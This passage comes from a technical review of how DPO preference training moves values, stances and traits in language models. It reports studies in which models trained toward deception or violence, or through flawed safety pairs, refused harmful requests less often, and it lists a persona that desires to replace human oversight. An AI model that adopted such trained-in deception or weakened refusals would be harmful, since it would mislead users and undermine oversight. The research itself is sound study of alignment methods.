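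The cause is how models represent tokens. A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state with that token's own vector. Suppose these vectors had only two coordinates, one for how negative the word is and one for how common it is as a short answer. Let No be (1, 1), Never (2, 0) and Yes (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, (−1, 1). This leaves the score of No unchanged, lowers the score of Never and raises the score of Yes. No and Never are both negative, but Never is more so, which is why the difference points away from negative words and towards Yes. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the score of No somewhat, but not always enough to offset this effect.

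For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Add up the hidden states across the chosen response to get $H_w$, and across the rejected response to get $H_l$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two responses more alike. In UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, high scores picked out the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Other measures, based on hidden states or on shared tokens, did not.

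The effect can be severe in ordinary safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, the model's refusal rate on a benchmark of such prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term that directly rewards the chosen response worked less well.

Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on test data and finds that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses drop sharply.

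Close matching may make displacement more likely, which complicates the advice to make the two responses alike in everything except the value. It won't necessarily do so, because CHES measures similarity in the model's hidden embeddings, where two texts that share most of their words but reverse a recommendation might be far apart. Pairs with a small value gap are a little like No and Never, and Arora and colleagues' empathy set probably contains many of them. These pairs teach the model little about the value and may also push it in an unintended direction.

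### The reference model and beta

Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint in DPO as implicit in the use of the reference model. This constraint is weaker than the one in RLHF, where PPO keeps sampling new responses and penalises the model wherever they drift from the reference model. DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. In the displacement example, the lost probability could therefore go to any response outside the pair without changing the loss on that pair.

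For a single pair, the reference model only sets the baseline from which DPO measures change. The loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. The gradient shrinks but never reverses, so it never moves the model back toward the reference.

The objective pulls the model back towards the reference only when labels disagree. In a large set of similar pairs, 22% might have reversed labels, the error rate of Zhang and colleagues' judge on one of its two value dimensions. If the model cannot tell which pairs are reversed, the opposing pushes balance when $\sigma(m)=0.78$, which gives a margin of about 1.27. The gap between the two log-probability changes is then 12.7 at a beta of 0.1 and 2.5 at a beta of 0.5. A larger beta therefore does keep the model closer to the reference here, as it is usually said to do.

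Value-labelled data often lacks this disagreement by design. In Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs, the supporting response is either always chosen or always rejected. When labels are perfectly consistent, no finite margin minimises the loss, whatever the beta. In practice, the change is limited mostly by the number of steps, the learning rate and interference between pairs that share the same weights.

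The choice of reference model also matters. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model. For pairs from other sources, which include most value-labelled responses, they recommend fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference, which brings the reference model closer to the text in the pairs.

Bhatia and colleagues report that, in their DPO tests on a 3B Llama model, a smaller beta led to smaller shifts in stance, which they attribute to the model staying closer to the reference. This is the opposite of the usual account, in which a smaller beta allows larger shifts. They did find the usual pattern with PPO.

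Both results are consistent with the formulas. In PPO, beta multiplies only the penalty, but in DPO it also multiplies the gradient, so a small beta means small steps. Let $u=\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ be the gap between the two log-probability changes for one consistently labelled pair. If each step's effect on $u$ is proportional to the gradient's coefficient, then $u$ grows at the rate $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$. Solving this equation gives the following gaps, with training time in arbitrary units.

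| Training time | Gap at beta 0.1 | Gap at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 12 |

Early in training, the model with the larger beta has moved three times as far from the reference model. Its gradient weight later falls sharply, because a larger beta makes the margin grow more for the same change in the model, and the model with the smaller beta overtakes it. A larger beta can therefore leave the model further from the reference after a short run, contrary to the usual account, but closer to it after a long one.

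Chai's *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* reports that a low beta produces gradients too weak to learn from ambiguous preferences, while a high beta amplifies updates and makes the model drift too far from the reference model. Bhatia and colleagues describe the same short-run pattern.

This explanation is uncertain because the calculation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes the updates very little. With Adam, much of the early advantage of a large beta should therefore disappear.

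The other problem is that Bhatia and colleagues' test of beta measures the share of responses that support a topic, not the divergence from the reference model, and the two need not change together. A model could drift a long way in style while keeping its stances, or drift so far that its muddled answers count as neutral.

In one experiment, however, a small beta did not keep the model near its reference. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) reports an average margin of 1.99 on the training data for one value, using Mistral 7B trained with a beta of 0.01. Dividing the margin by beta gives a very large gap of about 199 between the log-probability changes of the preferred and rejected responses. The experiment did not compare different betas.

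Bhatia and colleagues' result is plausible for their run, which lasted about 890 updates if they trained on all 9,453 prompts, but a smaller beta does not generally keep DPO closer to the reference. Comparing two model sizes at the same beta therefore also requires measuring how far each has moved from the reference, ideally by estimating the KL divergence on freshly sampled responses. Otherwise, a weaker shift in the larger model might just mean that its run ended earlier on its training curve.

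### Training many values at once

In a mixed dataset, training on one pair also changes the margins of other pairs. Im and Li's theorem describes this effect when the pairs cover many values. Their paper is a much revised version of *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), and in the new title they call the result "a theoretical scaling law".

The motivating case is a set of personas, such as a risk-averse one. Each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. For the risk-averse persona, the chosen response is Yes to a statement about playing it safe and No to one about enjoying large gambles, and the opposite answer is the rejected response. Im and Li count a pair as learned when its margin is positive, and the error rate is the share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less.

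The proof needs fairly strong assumptions:

- Responses are one token long, and training changes only the model's last layer. The hidden state for each prompt, $g(x)$, stays fixed.
- There are $K$ values, with $Q$ statements expressing each value and $Q$ opposing it, so the dataset has $N=2KQ$ pairs.
- Each hidden state is the sum of a component common to all prompts, a component for the value (pointing one way for agreement and the opposite way for disagreement), and random noise. The common component is between a quarter and a half as long as the value component, and the noise must be small.
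- The components for different values are at right angles, or extremely close to it.
- Each value shares a response token with only a few others. Given the limits on the common component, that means four at most.

Under these assumptions, the margin $r_j$ of pair $j$ changes over time as follows:

$$\tau\,\frac{dr_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\,\big(\mathbf{y}_{w,j}-\mathbf{y}_{l,j}\big)^{\!\top}\big(\mathbf{y}_{w,i}-\mathbf{y}_{l,i}\big)\;g(x_i)^{\!\top}g(x_j)$$

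Here $\tau$ sets the speed of training, and each $\mathbf{y}$ is a vector that is 1 at its token and 0 elsewhere. The sum adds the influence of every training pair $i$ on pair $j$. The factor $\sigma(-r_i)$ is the gradient weight from before. The product of the $\mathbf{y}$ terms is 2 if both pairs have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if those tokens are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no tokens in common. The last product measures how similar the model's representations of the two prompts are.

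Two cautious statements have similar hidden states and the same labels, so training on one raises the margin of the other. A cautious statement and a reckless one have reversed labels, but their value components also point in opposite directions, so the two minus signs cancel and training on one still raises the margin of the other. Statements about unrelated values share little beyond the common component, so they contribute much less to each other's margins.

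Only about one pair in $K$ therefore does much to increase a given pair's margin, and margins grow at a rate roughly proportional to $\beta^2/K$. Im and Li prove that, with high probability, every training pair has a positive margin, between 0.027 and $\log 3$ (about 1.1), after a time proportional to $K/\beta^2$. They also bound the error rate on new statements from the same distribution. At the noise level in the main version of the theorem, the bound has the form $2KQ^2e^{-cQ}$, where $c$ depends on how many values share tokens.

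The exponential in $Q$ outweighs the factor of $K$, so the number of samples needed per value grows only logarithmically with the number of values. As a rough illustration, suppose each value shares a token with one other and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability. If we leave out a term whose constant the proof does not specify, 10 values need about 760 statements on each side, 100 need about 850, and 1,000 need about 940. The total number of pairs still grows slightly faster than the number of values, from roughly 15,000 to 170,000 and then 1.9 million.

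The proof requires these figures, but they may be far higher than training needs in practice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained each of their adapters on around 137 pairs.

A positive margin means only that the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. The rejected response may still be the more likely of the two. Im and Li point out that, with margins no higher than $\log 3$, DPO cannot reverse the ranking of a pair if the reference model made the rejected response more than $3^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the chosen one. At a beta of 0.1, that is about 59,000 times, which corresponds to a log-probability difference of 11. Two paragraphs of text can easily differ by that much.

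To test the theory, Im and Li used the persona dataset, which has 500 statements on each side of every persona, and kept 10% for testing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, once with only the last layer trainable and once with all weights. As predicted, margins grew more slowly when there were more personas. They also trained all the weights of two other models on up to eight personas, with these error rates on the test statements:

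| Personas | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 18.3% |

A straight line fits each model's errors well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen, though each fit has only four points. The personas also differ from row to row. The single persona is support for rule utilitarianism, while the set of eight includes belief in gun rights, political conservatism and a desire to replace human oversight. Some of the increase could therefore come from harder personas rather than from having more of them.

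The experiments vary the number of values but never the number of samples per value, so they do not test the logarithmic law itself. They do support the prediction that more values slow learning down, although part of that slowdown occurs simply because each value gets a smaller share of every training step.

The models also seem to fall outside some of the proof's conditions. Im and Li find that Llama's hidden states for different personas are very similar until they subtract the shared component, after which the remaining parts are nearly at right angles. The near-right angles fit the assumptions well, but the high initial similarity does not. If the shared component is at most half as long as the value component, as the proof assumes, the similarity between statements about different values should average no more than 0.2, where 1 means identical. The personas also seem to share more tokens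 than the proof allows, since all 16 use Yes and No and each therefore shares its tokens with 15 others. The slowdown apparently does not need the theorem's exact conditions, but the calculated sample sizes may well depend on them.

Related values would be a harder case because their components are unlikely to be at right angles. Achievement and power, for example, are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, while achievement and caring conflict. The proof holds only for overlaps below 0.004 on the same scale, and only for single-token responses. Im and Li show that the equations for longer responses contain similar terms and others that depend on the model's probabilities at each position, but they do not prove a bound for these responses.

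This scaling law relates the number of values to the number of samples. It does not include the number of parameters, and all the tests used models with 7B or 8B parameters. A larger model might represent values more distinctly, which would make them easier to learn together, but the theorem takes the representation as given. It therefore cannot be used to predict whether a 70B model would need more or fewer pairs per value than an 8B model.

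## How far DPO moves the intended values

The reward margin on a pair can grow without any change that a user would notice, because it is calculated from two fixed responses and the user reads new ones. Researchers test whether a value has moved by sampling new responses before and after training and having a person or another model judge them. In these tests, the effect of DPO ranges from almost nothing to making a model that was mostly neutral on a topic nearly always take the trained side. The training pairs and the model's earlier training explain much of that range, and the choice of test and judge explains some of the rest.

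### Stances on disputed topics

Bhatia and colleagues built their test from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' collection of rated conversations. They turned participants' opening messages into questions and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o labels the stance of each response. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 responses. The test measures drift, the change in a stance's average probability over one stage of training. For example, if support rises from 20% to 70%, its drift is 0.5.

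SFT had the largest effect on the models' stances. When the researchers trained a 3B Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of the run. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, the neutral share rose by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. Each model moved toward the most common stance in its training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations are neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive, although developers use both datasets simply to teach models to follow instructions.

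DPO on ordinary preference data then had little effect on stances. After training on UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change had moved by more than 0.13, and the shifts on HH-RLHF were similarly small. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the cause was the data rather than the algorithm, because the chosen and rejected responses in both datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ more in length, tone or style.

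To test this, they made pairs with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5 72B respond to each twice, once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. They then trained two versions of each model, one with the supporting responses as chosen and one with the labels swapped. The table gives the drift in the stance that training favoured, for models that had already had SFT on WildChat.

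| Topic | Llama 3B, trained to support | Llama 3B, trained to oppose | Qwen 4B, trained to support | Qwen 4B, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Progressive economic policy | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Climate action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Racism | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
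| Average of all 11 topics | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The paper's main text presents the 0.46 drift for immigration as a change in support, but the appendix shows that it is a rise in opposition. Nearly all of that rise came from the neutral share, which fell by 0.40, while support fell by only 0.06.

The Qwen averages fit the researchers' view that DPO shifts a model only partway towards stances it rarely took after SFT, but the Llama averages don't. Llama drifted slightly further when trained to oppose, and on abortion it must have ended at least 90% opposed, so that shift was nearly complete. Drift is also an imperfect way to compare the two directions, since a stance that is already common has less room to grow.

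The swapped labels make this strong evidence that DPO can change a stance. Both versions were trained on the same prompts and responses, so if training had only made the models less evasive, both would have shifted in the same direction.

Some of the weak results may be due to the test. On family values, one training response favoured traditional families and the other favoured diverse ones. But GPT-4o judged whether a response supports "family and relationship values", which both arguably do. After Llama was trained on the traditional side, measured opposition rose by 0.20 and support by 0.18. The model may have moved a long way from one view of the family to the other without the test detecting it. The results on racism may have a similar problem, because a judge could count a response that takes racism seriously as support for the topic.

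The same pairs had much less effect with other algorithms. When the researchers trained Llama 3B to support immigration, support did not change under PPO and rose by 0.15 under SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. They attribute this to the objectives, since PPO penalises divergence and SimPO's training signal weakens once the model reaches a target margin. However, they ran DPO at twenty times the learning rate of the other two, which alone could account for much of the difference.

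Bhatia and colleagues also trained 8B models, but their appendix reports preference-training drifts only for the 3B Llama and the 4B Qwen. Its two tables for models that started from Alpaca list identical drifts for Llama and Qwen on every topic, so at least one table is probably a copying error. This study offered the best chance of comparing two sizes from one model family, but its figures do not make that possible.

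### Training compared with a system prompt

Arora and colleagues compared DPO with asking for a value, such as honesty, in the system prompt, and also tested the two together. They used 6,360 writing requests from IssueBench, which covers 212 political issues and includes requests for essays and deliberately bad raps. The Mistral model that had labelled their training pairs then listed the values in each response. The score is the share of responses whose list includes the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

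| Models | Neither | System prompt | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (three models) | 1–2% | 1–2% | 5–11% | 19–27% |
| SFT (two models) | 3% | 26–34% | 4% | 31–38% |
| Instruct (three models) | 3% | 16–54% | 4–5% | 22–56% |

In the instruct models, which had already gone through preference training, DPO alone added less than two percentage points. The prompt added far more, and using DPO with the prompt added another three to six points.

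In base models, by contrast, the prompt alone had no effect, presumably because they do not yet follow instructions, but DPO and the prompt together worked much better than DPO alone. Training on thousands of assistant responses may have taught these models to follow the prompt as well as to express the value. Prompting a base model for honesty after training it on a different value, such as humour, would help to separate the two effects.

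Beta made a large difference. With the prompt in place, lowering it from the table's 0.1 to 0.01 raised the expression of fairness from 47% to 82%, of honesty from 25% to 59% and of creativity from 22% to 51%. Lowering beta usually has this effect, but Bhatia and colleagues observed the opposite. Only empathy, deception and violence did not gain. Empathy was already at about 70%. Deception and violence have the two smallest training sets, so their runs may have been too short for such a small beta. The models' earlier safety training is another plausible explanation for these two. In the instruct and SFT models, neither was among the five values expressed most often, even after training for it.

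How often the intended value appeared also varied greatly between values at the same beta. With DPO and the prompt together, empathy appeared in 71% of responses, justice in 50%, curiosity in 14% and violence in 3%. The amount of data does not explain this order, since justice had 3,590 pairs and curiosity 15,758. Arora and colleagues infer that models pick up some values more easily than others. But an essay on a political issue is a natural place to mention justice and has little room for the follow-up questions that often count as curiosity. The percentages are also final levels rather than gains, so they favour values that were already common.

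The figures for DPO with the prompt average about 21% over the 15 values, but the model-by-model figures for what appears to be the same setting average about 34%, so comparisons within either set are safer than the absolute numbers.

A more basic worry is that one model, Mistral, labelled both the training data and the results. If Mistral labels a stock phrase such as "I understand how you feel" as empathy, the phrase will appear more often in the chosen responses, DPO will make it more common, and Mistral will then record more empathy. People and two larger models checked the training labels, but only Mistral scored the final responses. Empathy has the highest score at this beta, and human annotators confirmed its labels least often. The circularity matters much less for legality or violence, where annotators nearly always agreed with Mistral.

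The results do not consistently rise or fall with model size. With both methods, the largest model, the 13B OLMo, scored lowest among the base models and highest among the instruct models. Arora and colleagues caution that larger models need different amounts of data and differ in their sensitivity to prompts, and that training all the weights might give different results from LoRA.

### Advice matched to a person's values

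DPO did better against prompting in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments. They took 152 value profiles from a representative survey of 959 people in the United States, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. For each profile and test dilemma, their system picks the two values that bear on the dilemma and matter most to the person. It then applies the adapters for those values, names the values in the prompt, or does both.

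GPT-4o-mini rates from 1 to 6 how strongly the response expresses each value. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own priorities, counting only values relevant to the dilemma. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. With four values, a response that swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth scores 0.6.

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Average correlation |
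|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 0.292 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 |
| DPO adapters | 0.377 |
| DPO adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 |

Here DPO alone did as well as a carefully aimed prompt, even though each adapter had a very small training set. The most likely reason is that the two responses in each pair recommended different things, so the value gap between them was wide. The adapters also had a higher rank than those of Arora and colleagues (16 instead of 4), and the test dilemmas closely resembled the training ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed, but the small number of pairs evidently did not limit DPO much. In both experiments, combining DPO with a prompt worked better than using either alone.

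Advice matched people's values least well when they put self-enhancement values such as power first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model's defaults are cautious and prosocial, so steering towards status or wealth works against them. A breakdown by each person's top value supports this. The group with the lowest final correlation rose from −0.04 to 0.41, while the group with the highest rose from 0.24 to 0.61. The lowest group gained slightly more, so self-enhancement was hard to match because the model started further from it, and DPO with prompting did not fully close the gap.

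Human readers noticed smaller differences. In the study that compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of 51 people, naming the selected values in the prompt raised the human ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62 and left the other values unchanged. This is the intended pattern, but a reader could easily miss so small a change. The study also excluded the DPO-trained responses so that changes in style would not sway the raters. The evidence that DPO helped therefore rests on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. GPT-4o, from the same developer, wrote the full-length training responses, and the two models may well associate similar wording with achievement or tradition in advice.

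A model judge's scores can also depend on the values in a response when its task is to rate something else. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model score how well the reasoning in each response supported its recommendation, with instructions to ignore which side it took. On a sample that people also rated, the judge's score fell from 3.97 out of 5 for the untrained model to 3.41 for DPO with prompting, while people's scores fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.88. With prompting alone, the judge also scored advice based on personal values such as achievement lower than advice based on social values, 3.68 against 3.86. The researchers interpret this as partly an effect of the values themselves. If the judge of value expression has a similar bias, some of the trouble with self-enhancement could come from the scoring.

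### Traits that survive a contrary instruction

Maiya and colleagues measure which traits a model chooses to show rather than asking it to describe its own character, because earlier research found that such descriptions match people's impressions poorly. They give the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, tell it to adopt one without revealing which, and then send it an ordinary user request. GLM 4.5 Air judges from the response which trait the model adopted. From 25,000 of these choices among about 150 traits, the researchers calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A trait's score rises when the model picks it over others.

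Training on the loving constitution raised gentle and contemplative traits and lowered arrogance, while training on the malicious one had roughly the opposite effect. The constitutions describe only the traits to adopt, so the fall in opposing traits suggests that training affected more than the traits they list. The trait rankings of the three models (4B, 7B and 8B) also became more similar, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Learning from a single teacher probably contributed to this.

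DPO is not solely responsible for this. After it, the researchers ran a second training stage, SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which each model reflected on its new character or talked with a copy of itself. One experiment separates the effects of the two stages. The original model writes the first response in a conversation, the user asks for more, and the trained model continues. A small classifier then predicts which of the 11 characters wrote the continuation, and its performance is measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

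| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and the second stage | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone usually restored the character, even directly after a response that lacked it. The loss in this stage also included a small SFT term on the chosen responses and an extra divergence penalty, so it was not quite plain DPO.

The researchers also tried to make the models drop their character with eight instructions, including one to stop role-playing and respond naturally. Models given the character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept the character best on average. A user's later instructions can easily override a prompt, which is a good reason to train a value even where a prompt has the larger immediate effect, as it did for Arora and colleagues.

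GLM was both the teacher and the judge in the trait-choice test, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge may be circular. If GLM has a particular way of sounding gentle, it may detect that style in its students and miss other kinds of gentleness. The classifier is less exposed to this problem because all 11 characters share GLM's general style, so that style doesn't help it tell the characters apart.

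### A value that did not transfer

The dilemmas and value-laden questions in some of these tests closely resemble the training prompts. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used tests that differed more from the training data and found that DPO mostly failed. They started from 594 short statements expressing Schwartz's values, such as one about setting high standards and working to meet them. To weaken a value with DPO, they used a statement opposing that value as the chosen response and the original statement as the rejected one. For comparison, they used SFT to teach the model to rate that value's statements 1 out of 6 while keeping its usual ratings for the rest.

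The test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one example, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that puts less weight on security should be more likely to blame the writer. The score measures how much probability moves towards the expected verdict, and a shift of five percentage points from one verdict to its opposite counts as 10.

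| Model | SFT on ratings | DPO on statements |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 |

The labels behind the scores are reasonably sound. GPT-4o decided which value was central to each post and which verdict a weaker commitment to that value would favour. Two people checked 290 posts and gave these decisions average marks of 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5.

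These results don't show that SFT is generally better than DPO at changing values. The DPO pairs taught the models which statements to produce, whereas the SFT examples taught them to give a short judgement, which is closer to what the forum test requires. Still, the DPO-trained models saw many statements opposing security, and this had little effect on their verdicts on a loan. Pairs that apply the value to realistic requests, like those of Poole and Jahanbakhsh, are probably a safer choice.

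### When a refusal counts as a value

Results for Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, seem to contradict the finding that ordinary preference data leaves values almost unchanged. Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the model's values after successive stages of training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, although the DPO data was not built to shift any particular value.

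Without running the training, Sun and colleagues could predict to some extent which values DPO would change. For each DPO pair, they took the difference between the model's internal activations on the chosen and the rejected response, then checked how far these differences pointed along a direction that represented each value. Most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often after DPO. Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting this one tendency, rather than the detailed profile of values that the dataset had seemed to carry.

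A change in one habit, such as how readily a model complies with requests, can shift its scores on many values at once. Suppose a test counts refusing a request to read a partner's messages as respect for privacy, refusing to forge a reference as honesty, and refusing to copy a textbook as respect for the law. A model that becomes more willing to comply will score lower on all three values and higher on the values opposed to them. Its ranking of values may look thoroughly rearranged, even if its advice on ordinary problems hasn't changed.

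The two findings are therefore compatible. A preference dataset can have almost no gap in stance on abortion while the preferred response is still the more compliant one in pair after pair, and a model trained on it with DPO will learn that difference. There is a hint of the same effect in Bhatia and colleagues' figures. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations they examined, 62% were refusals, so many of the neutral responses from models trained on WildChat were probably refusals too. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the neutral share fell by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three reported topics. On abortion, support and opposition rose by almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.06, which looks more like a drop in refusals than a shift towards either side.

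Refusals can also make DPO look more successful at moving the intended value than it was. If the chosen responses in a privacy dataset are often refusals, DPO may teach the model to refuse more often in general, and a judge may count each refusal as a sign that the model values privacy. Researchers can check for this by reporting the refusal rate separately and scoring the value only on requests that the model answers both before and after training.

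## What else changes when one value is trained

Training a model on one value can unintentionally change other behaviours, such as how often it refuses requests. A model trained for honesty may also become more respectful, more cautious about dangerous requests, or more likely to tell users they are right.

### Why values move together

A response rarely expresses just one value. In the earlier example, the advice to lock a phone against a prying flatmate expressed both privacy and practicality. Arora and colleagues' selection rule controls only the target value, so if practicality is more common among the chosen responses in a privacy dataset than among the rejected ones, DPO also trains the model to express practicality.

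*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* uses stricter controls. It starts with SFT on the 19,748 examples left after a model removed anything relevant to the constitution's values. No preference pair appears in more than one of its 49 datasets, so shared pairs cannot explain why two values change together, although a single chosen response can still express both.

Choosing training pairs carefully would not remove every link between values. Im and Li's equation for the reward margin implies that training on one pair affects another more when the model represents their prompts similarly. If a model represents honesty and transparency in much the same way, it will be hard to teach it one without the other, and more pairs of the same kind won't help.

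Values can also conflict within a single response, as achievement and caring do in the residency dilemma. Less caring advice there is an intended result of training on achievement. A side effect would be the model also writing colder condolence letters, to which achievement is not relevant.

### Which values appear together

Arora and colleagues listed the values that each model expressed most often when responding to political writing requests. The models had been trained with DPO and were also instructed by system prompt to express the target value.

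| Trained value | Most frequent in base models | Most frequent in SFT and instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | honesty, respect, transparency, accuracy, persistence | honesty, respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy |
| Creativity | creativity, empathy, innovation, inclusivity, education | creativity, innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding |
| Justice | justice, fairness, equality, empathy, understanding | justice, fairness, accountability, equality, transparency |
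| Deception | deception, accuracy, compliance, persistence, empathy | transparency, accountability, understanding, respect, justice |
| Violence | compliance, empathy, understanding, accuracy, persistence | respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice, empathy |

These are rankings after training, so a value can appear because it was already common. Empathy is in the base models' top five for 12 of the 14 other trained values, so its presence is weak evidence about the effect of training any one of them. Values that appear in fewer lists are more informative. Among base models, transparency is in the top five only after training for honesty, innovation only after training for creativity, and equality only after training for fairness or justice.

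Even these links between values may not come from DPO. The system prompt alone could make an "honest" model more transparent, and the labelling model could easily label the same sentence both "honest" and "transparent".

After being trained and prompted to deceive, SFT and instruct models expressed transparency and accountability most often. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' earlier safety training prevailed.

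DPO alone left the number of distinct values in each model's responses close to its original level, while prompting alone reduced it in every model.

### Refusals, human-like language and accuracy

To test safety, Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether each response made a reasonable attempt to comply. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the originals. Models trained for violence or deception refused less often, and those trained for creativity refused least often.

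The surprising result for creativity is perhaps because a model trained to be creative treats a request for a dangerous tutorial as a writing exercise. But the creativity models also had about 48 times as much training as the violence models, since the creativity set has 30,779 pairs, the violence set has 637, and every run went through its data five times. With equal amounts of data, violence training might well have done more damage. The extra refusals after honesty or legality training are not clearly an improvement, because AdvBench has no harmless requests to test whether a model refuses too much.

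Another benchmark, AnthroBench, measures 14 kinds of human-like language, including claims to have feelings, a body or a personal history. Training for any of the 15 values increased empathetic language and validation, which means affirming the user's opinions and feelings. Models trained for empathy also claimed sentience and emotion more often. In Mistral Instruct, training for open-mindedness produced the largest increase in empathetic language, and training for humour led the model to claim a physical form. Expressions of desire were common before training and became less common in every case.

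If training for violence and training for empathy both make a model more validating, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the conversational style of the source datasets or fine-tuning itself. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels would help test this.

Arora and colleagues also describe the trained models as more sycophantic, but validating a user's feelings is weaker evidence of that. A model can tell a user that it is natural to worry about a mole without agreeing that the mole is cancerous. A direct test would check whether the model abandons correct answers when a user objects.

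Scores on question-answering benchmarks changed little. The table gives the average change across the 15 values on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | −0.01 | −0.01 | −5.63 |
| OLMo base | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.62 |
| Mistral base | 0.00 | −0.03 | −1.41 |
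| Llama SFT | 0.00 | −0.02 | −1.05 |
| OLMo SFT | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| Llama Instruct | 0.00 | 0.05 | 4.21 |
| OLMo Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Mistral Instruct | −0.01 | 0.00 | 3.11 |

TruthfulQA scores varied most, and training for honesty in particular raised them for the instruct models. The columns may use different units. The evaluation software normally reports accuracy on the first two benchmarks as a fraction. If those columns follow that convention, Llama Instruct's 0.05 on GSM8K would be a gain of five percentage points.

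### Measuring the trade-offs

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) propose a way to measure whether changes in one value are tied to changes in another, which a list of common values does not show. They had GPT-4o-mini write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 narrow values, it wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, giving 29,568 actions. The model under test rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention. Chen and Shen convert the ratings to scores from −1 to 1, then average them to get a score for each of ten broad Schwartz values.

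The gain is the change in the target value's average score, and a positive gain means success. The first step in measuring side effects is to divide the average change in each other value by the gain. If security is the target and rises by 0.2 while stimulation falls by 0.1, stimulation gets −0.5.

The "tax" itself is about correlation. Let $\delta_s(u)$ be the change in value $u$ on sample $s$, and let $R_{uw}$ be the rank correlation between $\delta_s(u)$ and $\delta_s(w)$ across samples. The tax for one value, and the normalised tax for all ten, are

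$$\mathrm{VAT}(u)=\sqrt{\sum_w R_{uw}^2},\qquad \mathrm{nVAT}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{u,w}R_{uw}^2}$$

A high nVAT means that values tend to shift on the same samples, for better or worse. But nVAT can miss a uniform loss. If training for achievement lowered caring by the same amount in every scene, the two changes would not be correlated and the tax would be zero. The average changes would show this loss, but Chen and Shen compare models and methods mainly by nVAT.

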